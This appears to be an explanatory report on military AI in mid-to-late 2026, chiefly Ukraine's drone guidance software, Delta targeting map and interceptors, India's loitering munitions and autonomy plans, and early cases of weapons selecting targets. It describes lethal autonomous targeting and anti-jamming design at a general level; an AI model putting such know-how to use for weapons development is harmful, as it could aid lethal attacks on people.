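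The PLA also has difficulty connecting its machines. Its engineers are still working on low bandwidth, delays and jamming, any of which could disrupt a swarm or a shared target list. An earlier study by CSET, the Georgetown University centre where McFaul and Probasco work, suggested that the PLA might respond by putting more AI inside each weapon, so that the weapon could work semi-autonomously or fully autonomously when the network fails. Jamming has also pushed Ukrainian designers towards putting more AI inside their weapons.

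China's personnel problems may be harder to fix than its technical ones. It has removed many senior officers, some without public announcement, according to Andrew Erickson's *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025). Their replacements will have to learn to command with both AI and people.

### New evidence by December 2026

In *Peace Disease* (November 2026), Jones, Heginbotham and Byman are sceptical about the PLA's readiness for war. They expect it to have trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and striking targets that the force had not planned for. The "order dispatch" scheme is meant to do this kind of targeting. The three also think that having both a military commander and a political commissar in charge of units could slow decisions. Software that produced targets faster would not help if the commander and commissar then disagreed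 about them.

The reported corruption includes falsified training certificates, maintenance records and evaluation reports. This could damage AI directly, because software trained on false records will make confident recommendations about equipment that doesn't work.

Jones and colleagues set out to find weaknesses in the PLA because they thought other studies focused too much on its strengths. Many of the people they interviewed serve in forces that might have to fight China. They also accept that the PLA has improved in almost every area. In early December, a Washington consultancy calculated that China's annual spending on military equipment had overtaken America's, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026).

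## What was Ukraine building?

In August 2026 Ukraine was fitting cheap drones with software that could finish an attack after Russian jammers cut off the pilot. It was also making interceptor drones to stop air raids, ground robots to take over dangerous work, and a digital map called Delta on which crews share targets. Troops were using most of this in combat, so the results are better evidence than American competition scores or Chinese television footage. However, nearly all the figures come from Ukraine's defence ministry or from companies that sell drones.

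### Why Ukraine turned to autonomy

Nazar Bigun, a young physicist, founded a volunteer group in 2023 that was eventually building 200 first-person-view (FPV) drones a month. Pilots at the front told drone makers like him that fewer of their attacks were succeeding. Russian troops had strung up nets, welded cages onto vehicles and put jammers around anything valuable. In 2024 Bigun co-founded NORDA Dynamics to write software that flies a drone on its final approach to the target without pilot control, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025).

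The army is also short of people. CSIS found that the army's main technological aim was to take soldiers out of direct combat. No written strategy stated this aim, but officers and manufacturers described it in much the same way. Software also shortens pilot training. Soldiers can learn to use a drone's autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while learning to fly by hand takes many hours of practice.

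Guidance software can save money by reducing the number of drones needed to hit a target. CSIS reports that crews with the software often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Ukraine's purchase plan for 2025 implies an average price of about $580 per FPV drone, so eight would cost about $4,640. If two guided drones did the same job, they would cost less in total as long as the software and its chip added less than $1,740 to the price of each drone.

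Engineers also get quick feedback from the front. NORDA gave its modules to FPV teams there and had reached the fifth version of its software by summer 2025. By then, a pilot could hand over control from 2 kilometres away, up from 400 metres.

Ukrainian law does not define "autonomous weapon", and CSIS found that Ukrainians often use "autonomous" for any uncrewed vehicle. When a Ukrainian announcement calls a drone "autonomous", a pilot may still choose the target and fly the drone nearly all the way there.

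### How units get their drones

Brave1, a government programme that began in 2023, connects weapons makers with soldiers and investors. It also funds and codifies weapons, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. Codification officially lists a product in the military's catalogue, which makes it easier for the armed forces to order. Robotics Press' *Ukraine Develops Infrared-Guided Interceptor Drones for Automated Targeting* reports more than 3,500 registered developments and more than 260 codified ones. If those figures are right, about 7% of the registered developments had been codified.

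The defence ministry's procurement agency buys drones in bulk from private makers, but units can also choose their own. They earn ePoints for hits they confirm in Delta (defence ministry, *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, 2026) and can exchange the points for equipment on Brave1's online marketplace. In August, Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia was creating a similar marketplace.

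The crews who fly a drone therefore help decide whether its maker sells any more. This is faster than the American system of holding a competition every six months. One drawback of the points is that a crew earns none for leaving a doubtful target alone.

### Delta

Delta is a map that soldiers open in a web browser or on a phone. More than 200,000 people have registered to use it, according to the ministry's *DELTA reaches over 200,000 registered users, Minister Shmyhal reports*. James Andreasen, an American helicopter pilot who spent six months with the US military's support group for Ukraine, described how it works in an August 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute:

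1. Drone crews stream video into a part of Delta called Vezha, or "tower", where one operator may have 30 feeds on screen.
2. Recognition software called Avengers scans the connected feeds and alerts the operator to a probable vehicle.
3. The operator looks at the picture, labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, perhaps just as "car", and publishes it on the map.
4. Other crews and analysts add their own sightings to the same entry. They can message the crew that made it.
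5. The commander responsible for the area, who often already has the authority to strike, chooses a weapon.
6. A crew attacks and records the result in Delta.

People check the target at the third and fifth steps. Andreasen writes that in the American system, a report usually passes up through several headquarters before an order comes back down, and the vehicle may have left by then. The Ukrainian method saves that time, but fewer people look at each target before someone fires.

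Andreasen wants the US Army to buy Delta. He reports that a platoon-sized Ukrainian team using it stopped an American armoured brigade at a recent exercise in Germany. He credits organisation and experience as much as software.

The ministry says Avengers finds 70% of enemy targets. Andreasen is more specific, saying it detects 70% of the vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes and takes about 2.2 seconds for each. Neither gives a false-alarm rate, which is needed to work out what share of the alerts are correct.

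Avengers also processes only part of the video from the front. Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, or over 2 million a month. Avengers processes more than 100,000 a month, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. If the ministry counts streams the same way in both figures, that is about 4 or 5% of the total.

In June 2026 units confirmed 200,218 hits in Delta, almost twice as many as in January. The total includes Russian drones they shot down. Almost 240,000 of the reports Delta collected over a year concerned enemy personnel. The video makes these figures better evidence than an ordinary wartime tally, but the ministry counts the hits, and most of them probably did not involve AI.

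### Battlefield video as training data

Much of the video is later used to train new software. A platform called Avengers Labs holds 5 million battlefield frames in which people have marked tanks, artillery, air defences, drones and infantry. UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet, reports that some of the videos show a soldier jumping or a driver swerving to escape a drone. Software trained on such scenes could learn to follow a person trying to get away.

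Recognition software works best in places like those it was trained on, so data from its own battlefields gives Ukraine an advantage that an army at peace, like China's, cannot easily match.

A cabinet resolution in March 2026 opened the data to companies and foreign partners, and by August the first Ukrainian companies had signed licences. Another platform, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on visual and thermal images of Russian drones. Ukraine built it with Palantir, the American company that also makes Maven. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

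Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany in April (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). On 24 August, the day before the UN appeal, Britain signed an agreement that made it the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs. The first technology due from the agreement turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that will protect a British base from "protestors and hostile actors", according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*.

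Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that British companies have to work inside Ukraine's secure system and cannot download the images. Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays its release to protect troops. The delay holds back data on the newest Russian camouflage and decoys, which the software most needs to learn.

### Modules for the final approach

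NORDA doesn't build drones. Its product, Underdog, is a small module that adds a target lock to drones from other makers.

The New York Times watched a test in which the driver of an SUV tried to evade an unarmed drone. The software guided the drone to the car each time, and the pilot took back control just before impact. The conditions were easy, with daylight, a clear view and no other traffic. By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to units fighting in the east.

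A rival, The Fourth Law, makes a module called TFL-1 that guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. In September 2025 the module became standard on the Vyriy-10, a widely used FPV drone. The company's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told Litnarovych of UNITED24 Media that the module made strikes two to four times as effective.

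That roughly matches what CSIS concluded from its interviews, that autonomous navigation made success three to four times as likely. But the success rates it gives are consistent with anything from 3.5 to 8 times.

Andreasen, by contrast, writes that experienced pilots often fly the final approach by hand because they destroy more targets that way. They can choose the exact spot to hit and notice when the software has locked onto the wrong thing.

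Both accounts can be true if the software mainly helps weaker pilots and jammed flights. Suppose an expert hits 80% of the time with a working radio link and never without one, while the software hits 60% of the time either way. The expert then does better flying by hand if jamming breaks fewer than a quarter of the links, and better with the software if it breaks more. A novice who hits 30% of the time always does better with the software.

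In 2024 the army began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million that Ukraine built that year. In December 2025 The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still far more common. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that large-scale use of the modules on FPV drones began in 2025, and that in spring 2026 the software began to guide fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones against Russian convoys up to about 150 miles (240 kilometres) behind the front. Axe thinks this could prove decisive. Guidance matters a great deal at that distance because the curve of the Earth can block a pilot's signal even without jamming.

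### Bumblebee

The Bumblebee is a small quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. According to DroneXL (2026), an autonomous Bumblebee attack stopped a Russian supply truck behind enemy lines in January 2025. In April, two Bumblebees attacked an armoured vehicle fitted with anti-drone protection. It kept moving after the first hit, and the second immobilised it. By that spring, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions, according to a pamphlet from the manufacturer.

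"Autonomous" probably refers only to the final approach. The New York Times described one Bumblebee attack on a suspected Russian drone team in a warehouse in the village of Borysivka. Jammers had already defeated two ordinary drones there. The pilot aimed the Bumblebee's camera at one side of a building, and his navigator compared the image with a map and agreed it was the right one. The pilot then flicked a switch. The drone lost its radio link on the way down, but it carried on and exploded against an outer wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone inside.

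This attack was semi-autonomous because two people had chosen the building. The drone hit the building it was told to hit, but its software did not establish whether the Russians were still there. That judgment relied on earlier surveillance.

Russian soldiers found that jamming had no apparent effect on Bumblebees, so they had to shoot them down. A Russian technical report on a damaged one praised its electronics but noted faults typical of a prototype. Schmidt's venture, now called Perennial Autonomy, has since sold a second version to the US Army, which can use it to destroy hostile drones in the air or follow them back to their operators, according to Janes.

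### Swarmer

Swarmer, now based in Texas, makes the Ukrainian swarm software described earlier, which crews usually used with three drones at a time. In a press release, the company says the software was first used in combat in April 2024 and has been used in more than 100,000 combat missions since. A mission with one or two drones presumably counts the same as one with eight.

Swarmer sold shares at $5 each in its March 2026 IPO, and they closed at $31 on the first day, according to Bloomberg's *AI Drone Software Stock Jumps 520% in Best IPO Since Newsmax* (2026). The closing price valued the company at around $370 million.

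Another Ukrainian product, Sine Engineering's Pasika, lets one operator manage dozens of drones at once, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). This reduces the number of pilots needed, but it doesn't by itself make the drones a swarm.

### Interceptor drones

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of Shaheds, long-range drones that carry an explosive charge. Shooting them down with missiles would be too expensive, so Ukraine builds small, fast drones that chase the Shaheds and hit them.

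An interceptor costs $3,000 to $5,000, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy put the average success rate at 68%, according to UNITED24 Media. At that rate, each successful interception would cost about $4,400 to $7,400, against a Shahed that can cost $100,000 or more. Ukrainian forces were receiving about 950 interceptors a day in December 2025, RBC-Ukraine reported. UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* cites the army's commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, as saying that interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026.

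People still steer many interceptors, but faster targets are making that harder. The ministry's *Ukraine’s air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026) reports that 1,460 of the 3,336 Shahed-type drones Ukraine shot down that month were jet-powered. A jet Shahed flies at around 400 km/h, so it covers about 28 metres in the roughly quarter of a second a person takes to react.

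In June the ministry announced an interceptor drone that automates 95% of the work between launch and impact. The remaining 5% includes the choice of target. The operator follows targets on a screen, picks one and gives the command to attack. The drone then finds the Shahed, identifies it, follows it and strikes. The drone had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region less than a year after it was a prototype, according to the ministry's *Next-generation interceptors*.

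Other automated interceptors were further from regular use. Shevchenko reported in *Ukraine is testing AI-powered interceptor drones to combat ‘Shaheds’* that SkyFall had demonstrated one at a test site against a lightweight imitation Shahed. Janes (2026) found that at least two companies were testing jet-powered interceptors in June. One had shot down a Russian drone, but not a jet-powered one.

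Software can pick out a Shahed drone more easily than a truck because the sky is mostly empty and few friendly aircraft look like a Shahed. Nobody is on board the drone, and the main danger to civilians comes from falling wreckage.

### Ground robots

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Some of the robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, but people controlled all the machines remotely and left no decisions to software.

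The Associated Press reported on the day of the UN appeal that Ukraine's ground robots mainly carried supplies to infantry and brought back the wounded. Ukraine wanted many more armed robots to relieve its outnumbered infantry, but had made limited progress.

Driving is harder to automate than flying, because the ground is full of mud, craters and fallen trees. In late August the 429th Achilles Brigade tested an AI navigation system on TerMIT robots during a combat mission. The system looks for a path or for tracks left by other vehicles, then estimates whether the robot can get through, without needing to identify an obstacle as a tree or a wrecked car. At night it uses a thermal camera.

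The manufacturer TENCORE called a 17-hour trip by its ground robots the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground robots, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). But the company was still working on robots that could keep going without an operator, radio link or satellite signal, which most of its customers want.

### What was common in August 2026?

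The table separates equipment in regular use from trials. The figures are the best available, and few come from anyone independent.

| System | Use in August 2026 | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta with Avengers | Routine | Finds 70% of visible vehicles and equipment | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
| Terminal guidance | Widespread, on an unknown share of drones | 70–80% success, against 10–20% without | Officers and manufacturers, to CSIS |
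| Interceptor drones, including piloted ones | Routine | 68% success | Zelenskyy, via UNITED24 Media |
| Interceptor with 95% automation | Combat tests, with wider use planned | Has downed Shaheds | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
| Swarmer's software | In combat, usually with few drones | Over 100,000 missions | Swarmer |
| Armed ground robots | Limited | One early attack without infantry | CSIS |
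| AI navigation for ground robots | Combat trial | One 17-hour route | TENCORE, via Militarnyi |

The ministry wants AI on every drone at the front. Ukraine allotted money for 9 million drones in 2026, according to Kryzhanivska. That is 180 times the number of modules NORDA had supplied by the end of 2025. Other companies also make modules, but the goal still looked distant.

Andreasen calls systems that search for, select and attack targets independently "uncommon". The ministry, however, lists a very similar mission among the most common uses of software trained on Avengers data. In its description, a drone enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The drone is an autonomous weapon only if that logic lets it strike without reporting back first.

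### Autumn 2026

Armed ground robots seem to have become more common within months. In early November, Russian sources reported an attack by 28 of them near Lyman, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. The report is unconfirmed, though it doesn't come from a manufacturer.

Links can also fail without jamming. That same month, new speed limits on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted Ukrainian helicopter crews and jet interceptors hunting Shaheds. Kryzhanivska wrote that after three days, all missions using the service had reportedly failed. This gave Ukraine another reason to automate, because a drone that can finish its mission alone doesn't depend on a foreign company's settings.

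Ukraine continued to attract money and partners. Britain invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the Avengers data, especially for drones that work without radio or satellite signals. Pai Defence, a British-Ukrainian company, raised $5 million to expand its AI drone detection along the front (Laichter, 2026, *AI to predict Russian drone flight paths attracts $5 million in investment*). Kryzhanivska reported in October that Nova Poshta, Ukraine's largest private delivery company, had begun shooting down Shahed drones.

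Russia was automating as well. On 2 December it struck Kyiv with drones that used an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska. Over 48 hours it sent some 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against the city in daylight, when they are easier to shoot down. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks Russia was using the raids partly to calibrate its optical guidance, and that footage posted by residents helped it see what the drones had hit.

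## What was India building?

By August 2026 India owned weapons that could choose their own targets, but they came from Israel and used an old design that needed no AI. India's own military AI mostly helped people track aircraft, watch borders and read reports. Its armed forces' plans for swarms and autonomous weapons went well beyond any order on the public record.

### Who decides, designs and builds

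The defence ministry created two AI bodies in 2019, on the advice of a task force led by the chairman of Tata Sons, one of India's largest companies. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022), the defence minister chairs the Defence AI Council, which gives guidance. The ministry's top official for defence production chairs the Defence AI Project Agency, which is meant to get AI into use. The law firm ELP says the agency sets standards and procedures for AI projects, writes the policy on who owns the results, and provides for choosing partner companies.

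Neither body buys weapons. Large purchases need approval from a separate Defence Acquisition Council, which the defence minister also chairs. Gowri (2025) says the two AI bodies enabled joint planning across the army, navy and air force, but by autumn 2026 the army and the air force each had its own drone roadmap.

The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), a state body, designs weapons, and companies manufacture them. OpenGov Asia reports that DRDO has three AI laboratories and that each of its weapon-systems laboratories has a group looking for ways to add AI to products. Bharat Electronics, a state-owned company, built the army's air-defence network, Akashteer. It also works on surface-to-air missiles and defences against drones, according to New Kerala.

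Start-ups take part through Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), a defence ministry scheme that sets them military problems and helps pay for solutions. In the opinion piece *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code*, the civil servant Ranjan (2026) counts about 650 iDEX contracts by October 2026. These contracts normally pay for prototypes, so the number is a poor guide to what troops have received.

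### The four days of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants based in Pakistan, which denied involvement. India struck nine sites on 7 May, and the two countries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May.

The most useful independent account of the campaign, which India called Operation Sindoor, is *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Ladwig, 2026). Ladwig, of King's College London, compared official statements from both sides with press reports, satellite images and photographs of debris. On the first night India did not attack Pakistan's air defences, apparently to signal restraint, and probably lost at least two fighters. From 8 May it attacked Pakistani radars with uncrewed weapons.

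The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, finds radars by the signals they transmit. Operators program it with a search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. It circles until it detects a match, then dives at the source. Nobody approves the individual target, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon, although comparing signals with a stored list requires no machine learning. The Harop, a later model, also has a camera that lets an operator pick the target or call off the attack.

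Analysts judged that debris in Pakistan was consistent with these two weapons and with Banshee target drones. India flew the Banshees as decoys, presumably to tempt Pakistani crews into switching on their radars. Pakistan acknowledged activity at about eleven sites, four wounded soldiers and partial damage to a radar, and said one civilian had died. India said it hit four air-defence sites the following night and destroyed one radar. Pakistan said it shot down 48 drones. Ladwig finds the public evidence for that second night thinner.

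Ladwig doesn't distinguish between the Harpy and the Harop, although the difference matters for human control. Operators may have picked every radar if India used Harops, whereas people chose only the area and the type of radar if it used Harpys.

That month, SSPC (2025) noted that Indian officials had not confirmed which weapons India had used. A year later, The Week's *Evolution of India’s defence* (2026) reported that the army had operated the Harpys and Harops, while navy commandos had used two other loitering munitions, the Palm 120 and the "AI-enabled" Palm 400. "AI-enabled" could mean anything from a target lock to software that selects targets.

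### Akashteer and the drone raids

Pakistan sent more than 300 of its own drones in the first major night raid and about 600 in the second, according to estimates by the military historian Adrien Fontanellaz, whom Ladwig cites. Many were cheap decoys, which could force Indian crews to switch on their radars and reveal the radars' positions.

India's defenders therefore kept most radars off most of the time. Akashteer and a similar air force network combined brief radar readings with camera images, intercepted signals and reports from civilians, so each unit could see what others had detected without turning on its own radar. Older anti-aircraft guns and jammers stopped many of the small drones.

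An Indian government explainer, published within days of the ceasefire, credited Akashteer with stopping every incoming projectile. Ladwig, however, found that low-flying drones exploited gaps in coverage along the border of Jammu and Kashmir, and that India's claims to have intercepted ballistic missiles remain unconfirmed. Pakistan's claim to have destroyed one of India's Russian-made S-400 air-defence batteries is also disputed.

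Even Ladwig's more cautious account of the network is not fully independent, because it draws on a 2025 Carnegie Endowment article that concluded India had achieved "complete military dominance". Both sources describe the network as helpful, but neither gives interception rates that would show how much it helped.

It is also unclear how much of this was AI. Sareen's *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia* describes the Indian military as using AI systems ranging from autonomous drones to predictive logistics. In evidence to parliament published in the Standing Committee on Defence's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), an army representative said that Akashteer creates a unified, automated picture in real time, but did not mention AI. Computers merged radar tracks long before machine learning became common, so Akashteer may not use AI. It is best described as a decision-support system,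 since it shows crews what is in the air and they decide whether to fire.

Bharat Electronics won the Akashteer contract in March 2023 for 19.8 billion rupees, then about $240 million. By late 2024 the army had 107 of the 455 units it wanted, and it expected the rest by March 2027. If deliveries kept to that schedule, the network was less than half complete during the conflict.

The fighting sped up other purchases. The government gave the forces emergency powers to buy drones, counter-drone weapons, precision ammunition and surveillance equipment. The chief of defence staff told the Standing Committee on Defence that equipment from earlier emergency purchases had proved useful in the operation. The army also formed Rudra brigades, which permanently combine infantry, tanks, artillery, air defence and drones, and Ashni platoons, which fly drones for infantry battalions.

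### Loitering munitions

India's best-known domestically made loitering munition is the Nagastra-1, which a soldier can carry. The army ordered 480 and had received the first 120 by June 2024. An operator picks the target through the drone's camera, and AI has no documented role in the selection. The operator can also abort the attack, in which case the drone lands by parachute and can be reused.

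In April 2026 the Indian Army published a long-term plan for drones and loitering munitions. *Indian Army unveils comprehensive UAS and loitering munitions technology roadmap* (Overell, 2026) describes the plan as guidance on the capabilities the army wants to pursue in the coming years. Companies can use the plan to decide what to develop, but they still have to win orders.

### Towards an Indian autonomous weapon

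The army had already begun exploring weapons that choose their own targets. A pilot study for the defence ministry examined their potential and the problems of control and accountability. It also found a gap between India's aspirations and what its defence industry could do, according to The Hindu's *MoD study on AI-powered weapons highlights gap between India’s aspirations and capabilities*.

In April 2025, the month before the conflict, the army ran an experiment with its own drones. Its representative told parliament that the aim was to develop "indigenous autonomous weapon systems with desired lethal payload and appropriate human control". The experiment was meant to test what India could already do and produce a plan for bringing such weapons into service. The representative gave no results and didn't explain what level of control the army considers appropriate. Appropriate control could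 mean that a person approves each attack, or only sets the area and switches the weapon on.

A policy for all three services followed. In *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare*, Pubby (2026) reported in March that the policy formally embraced lethal autonomous weapons, drone swarms and AI-powered cyber operations while retaining "meaningful human oversight". In a short review, *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, Bose, a research intern at an Indian consultancy, praises the policy's emphasis on accountability but finds little detail on deadlines, budgets or ways to measure progress. NDTV reported that India has also developed a framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy and presented it in Geneva.

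These steps make India's interest in autonomous weapons unusually explicit. They are weak evidence that it was close to fielding one of its own.

### Swarms

At a parade in January 2021, the Indian army showed 75 drones simulating attacks on targets such as tanks. Two years later, the Bengaluru start-up NewSpace Research and Technologies delivered 100 swarm drones to the army. The order was small, and there is no public record of how the drones perform when an enemy jams them.

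Oneindia gives a much higher number, reporting that the army flew swarms of more than 500 drones in exercises in 2024. The report gives too little detail to tell whether one system coordinated all of them or several teams flew at once. It describes better surveillance as the swarms' main benefit and says the army stopped short of fully autonomous attacks. No public evidence shows Indian swarm software selecting targets.

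India is further behind on drones that accompany fighters. DRDO's chairman told parliament in early 2026 that the organisation would soon start work on technologies for a future fighter, including technology for one piloted aircraft to work with several uncrewed ones. The US Air Force awarded production contracts for such drones a few months later.

### Border surveillance

India's largest order for surveillance drones is for 31 MQ-9Bs from the American company General Atomics. India signed the deals, worth about $3.5 billion, in October 2024, and the first drones are due in 2029. The drones can carry missiles, but crews on the ground fly them and choose the targets.

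AI has a clearer role in software that monitors camera and sensor feeds and alerts soldiers to people or vehicles near the border. The benefits are hard to verify. Oneindia reports that robot sentries under human direction have reduced infiltration attempts by about 15% since 2023 on the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. But infiltration also depends on the weather, the number of Indian patrols and decisions in Pakistan, so a fall of that size could have other causes.

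In December 2022 Chinese troops tried to overwhelm Indian positions in the Yangtse sector, in India's far north-east. Indian officers had apparently known what was coming, and observers assumed that the United States had warned them. Joshi reports that the head of India's nuclear forces said at an AI summit in 2026 that the army had instead used AI tools to predict the Chinese moves. Nobody has published how often the tools raised false alarms, so one correct prediction does not show that they were reliable.

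### Missiles and air defence

DRDO told the Standing Committee on Defence that the Defence Acquisition Council had approved 22 of its systems in the 2025–26 financial year, worth about 1.3 trillion rupees ($14 billion). They include BrahMos cruise missiles, air-to-air missiles, radars for the mountains and the Quick Reaction Surface-to-Air Missile (QRSAM), a truck-mounted system for shooting down aircraft. DRDO also reported signed contracts for 11 products, worth 260 billion rupees ($2.8 billion).

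Little of this has a documented connection to AI. DRDO has finished a project on seekers that combine two sensors for terminal guidance, which should make a missile harder to fool. It isn't clear from the project's name whether the missile recognises its target or only follows one a crew has locked onto. Another missile, launched from a drone, was still in development trials. DRDO's representative called it a very new concept, but American drones fired missiles in combat in 2001.

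Bharat Electronics and DRDO are also working on Project Kusha, a long-range missile system similar to the S-400. Public TV's *Standing Committee praises DRDO for Rs 2.64 lakh crore savings, tech breakthroughs* says both that DRDO has deployed an air-defence shield around Delhi and that the ministry is still processing the project. The second claim is more plausible, because a shield that was already deployed would not need processing.

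### The army's AI roadmap

*Army plans rollout of AI by 2026-27* (Dutta, 2025) described an internal army plan in July 2025, citing unnamed sources. The army wanted to use AI to coordinate drones, monitor the battlefield, simulate combat for training and support decisions. Its immediate priorities were more ordinary, including chatbots and language models that condense long reports. LAEX's *Drone swarming to smarter war rooms* adds that a task force under the army's information systems directorate would oversee the work.

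Even a program that only summarises reports can affect an attack, for example by leaving out a line about children near a building.

The deadline was the financial year that began in April 2026, which was well under way by August. In February the army had shown several AI systems at a summit in Delhi, including tools for disaster prediction and cybersecurity, according to New Kerala's *Indian Army Unveils Indigenous AI Arsenal at AI Summit 2026* (2026). But the same month, its representative told parliament that a powerful AI computing cloud for all three services was still to come. The army can run a chatbot without that cloud, but would find it much harder to process video from thousands of drones.

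The table sets out what each system does about targets.

| System | Status in August 2026 | Who or what selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | In service, possibly used in May 2025 | The weapon, by matching radar signals |
| Harop | In service, possibly used in May 2025 | An operator, or the weapon when it homes on a radar |
| Nagastra-1 | 480 ordered, 120 delivered by June 2024 | An operator |
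| Army's own autonomous weapon | Experiment in April 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Swarm drones | 100 delivered in 2023 | Undisclosed; software divides the tasks |
| MQ-9B | 31 ordered, first due in 2029 | A crew on the ground |
| Border surveillance software | In use, quantity unclear | People, with alerts from AI |
| Akashteer | 455 units planned by March 2027 | Crews, with an automated air picture |
| QRSAM | Approved, with no delivery date announced | Crews; AI has no documented part |

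### What was holding India back?

India wants to make its own weapons, and the ministry reserves 75% of its budget for major purchases for Indian suppliers. But an Indian weapon can contain a lot of foreign parts. Under the ministry's rules, at least half of the required Indian content must be materials, components or software made in India. If a purchase requires 50% Indian content, these could make up as little as 25% of its value. In February 2025 the ministry cancelled orders for 400 logistics drones because they contained Chinese components, which it feared might be a security risk near the Chinese border.

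Purchases are slow too. Between April 2024 and December 2025 the ministry approved 21 army purchases worth 1.6 trillion rupees (about $17 billion), and all of them were still in the buying process when it reported to parliament in early 2026. Approval is the first formal step, followed by bids, trials and price negotiations. Even that step can take years. The army finished QRSAM's evaluation flights in September 2022, but the ministry did not approve the purchase until July 2025. Emergency purchases avoid much of the delay, but they are better suited to equipment already in production than to software that still needs years of development.

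DRDO funds new ideas in small amounts. Its Technology Development Fund can give a company up to 500 million rupees ($5.4 million) for a project. The fund's 81 current projects, which cover all kinds of defence technology, cost 3.24 billion rupees in total, an average of 40 million ($430,000), or 8% of the maximum. DRDO also admitted that it can't match private salaries for AI specialists, and it plans to fund start-ups that can.

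Larger sums may follow. Business Today's *AI in warfare* (April 2026) reported that the ministry was in advanced talks with Sarvam AI and other Indian start-ups about a defence AI centre costing 3 billion rupees, three times the dedicated annual AI fund. According to Bhattacharjya (2025) in *Defence R&D*, the ministry has also set up a "future warfare fund", though its purpose is broader than AI.

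All of this is hard to judge because India mostly announces that a test succeeded without publishing the results. American drone makers have public competition scores, and Ukraine counts hits recorded on video. When members of parliament asked how DRDO measures its work against foreign technology, a ministry representative replied, "The answer is, today we do not have, to be honest," and promised a better answer within six months, or by about August 2026.

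Takshashila Institution's *New Tech, New Tenacity, Old Tensions?* finds that some of the parliamentary defence committee's recommendations in March 2026 repeated those of committees in the previous three parliaments. The committee's call to use AI to modernise state-owned arms companies was new.

### Autumn 2026

In September the air force issued its own drone roadmap, which sets out its priorities for companies, universities and laboratories. Rana (2026), in *How the Indian Air Force is preparing for drone warfare*, explains that the air force was preparing for possible swarm attacks from the west and the north, where India borders Pakistan and China.

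Ranjan argued in October that India now had the components of a home-grown defence AI, and pointed to Germany, whose parliament had approved its first large order of AI-guided strike drones in February. That order, at about 536 million euros, was worth nearly three times as much as all of India's emergency contracts from June 2025.

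## Has a weapon already chosen its own target and killed people?

A weapon has probably chosen its own target and killed people, but no independent investigator has confirmed a case in which software singled out people to attack. The best-documented recent case is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Its operators had sent it to a particular gas station, and its software was apparently meant to choose what to hit there, but it crashed into a wall first. A Ukrainian drone maker describes a clearer case from about 2024, in which ten drones hunted on their own and killed Russian soldiers, but he is the only source for it.

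The table compares the main claims by who makes them, what evidence there is, and what people left to the machine.

| Case | Who vouches for it | Evidence | What people chose | What the software chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Ukrainian officers, investigators and drone experts | Debris, computers from the drones, and code that Ukrainian officials have described | One gas station | What to hit there, probably a propane tank |
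| Test near Bakhmut, about 2024 | The drones' maker | His own account | An area and a time | Everything to attack in that area |
| Russian V2U drones, 2025 | Mainly one Ukrainian adviser | Reports of attacks, one of them on a market | Unclear | Reportedly the target |
| Russian Veter drones, by May 2025 | A campaigning think tank | A count of drones sent to Ukraine | Unclear | Unclear |
| Libya, 2020 | UN experts | Two paragraphs in a long report | Unclear | Unclear |

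### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone made of plywood and simple parts. A pilot normally flies it by radio. On 3 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using an AI version in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). He had earlier described a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna, and thought then that full autonomy, from navigation to attack, might come soon.

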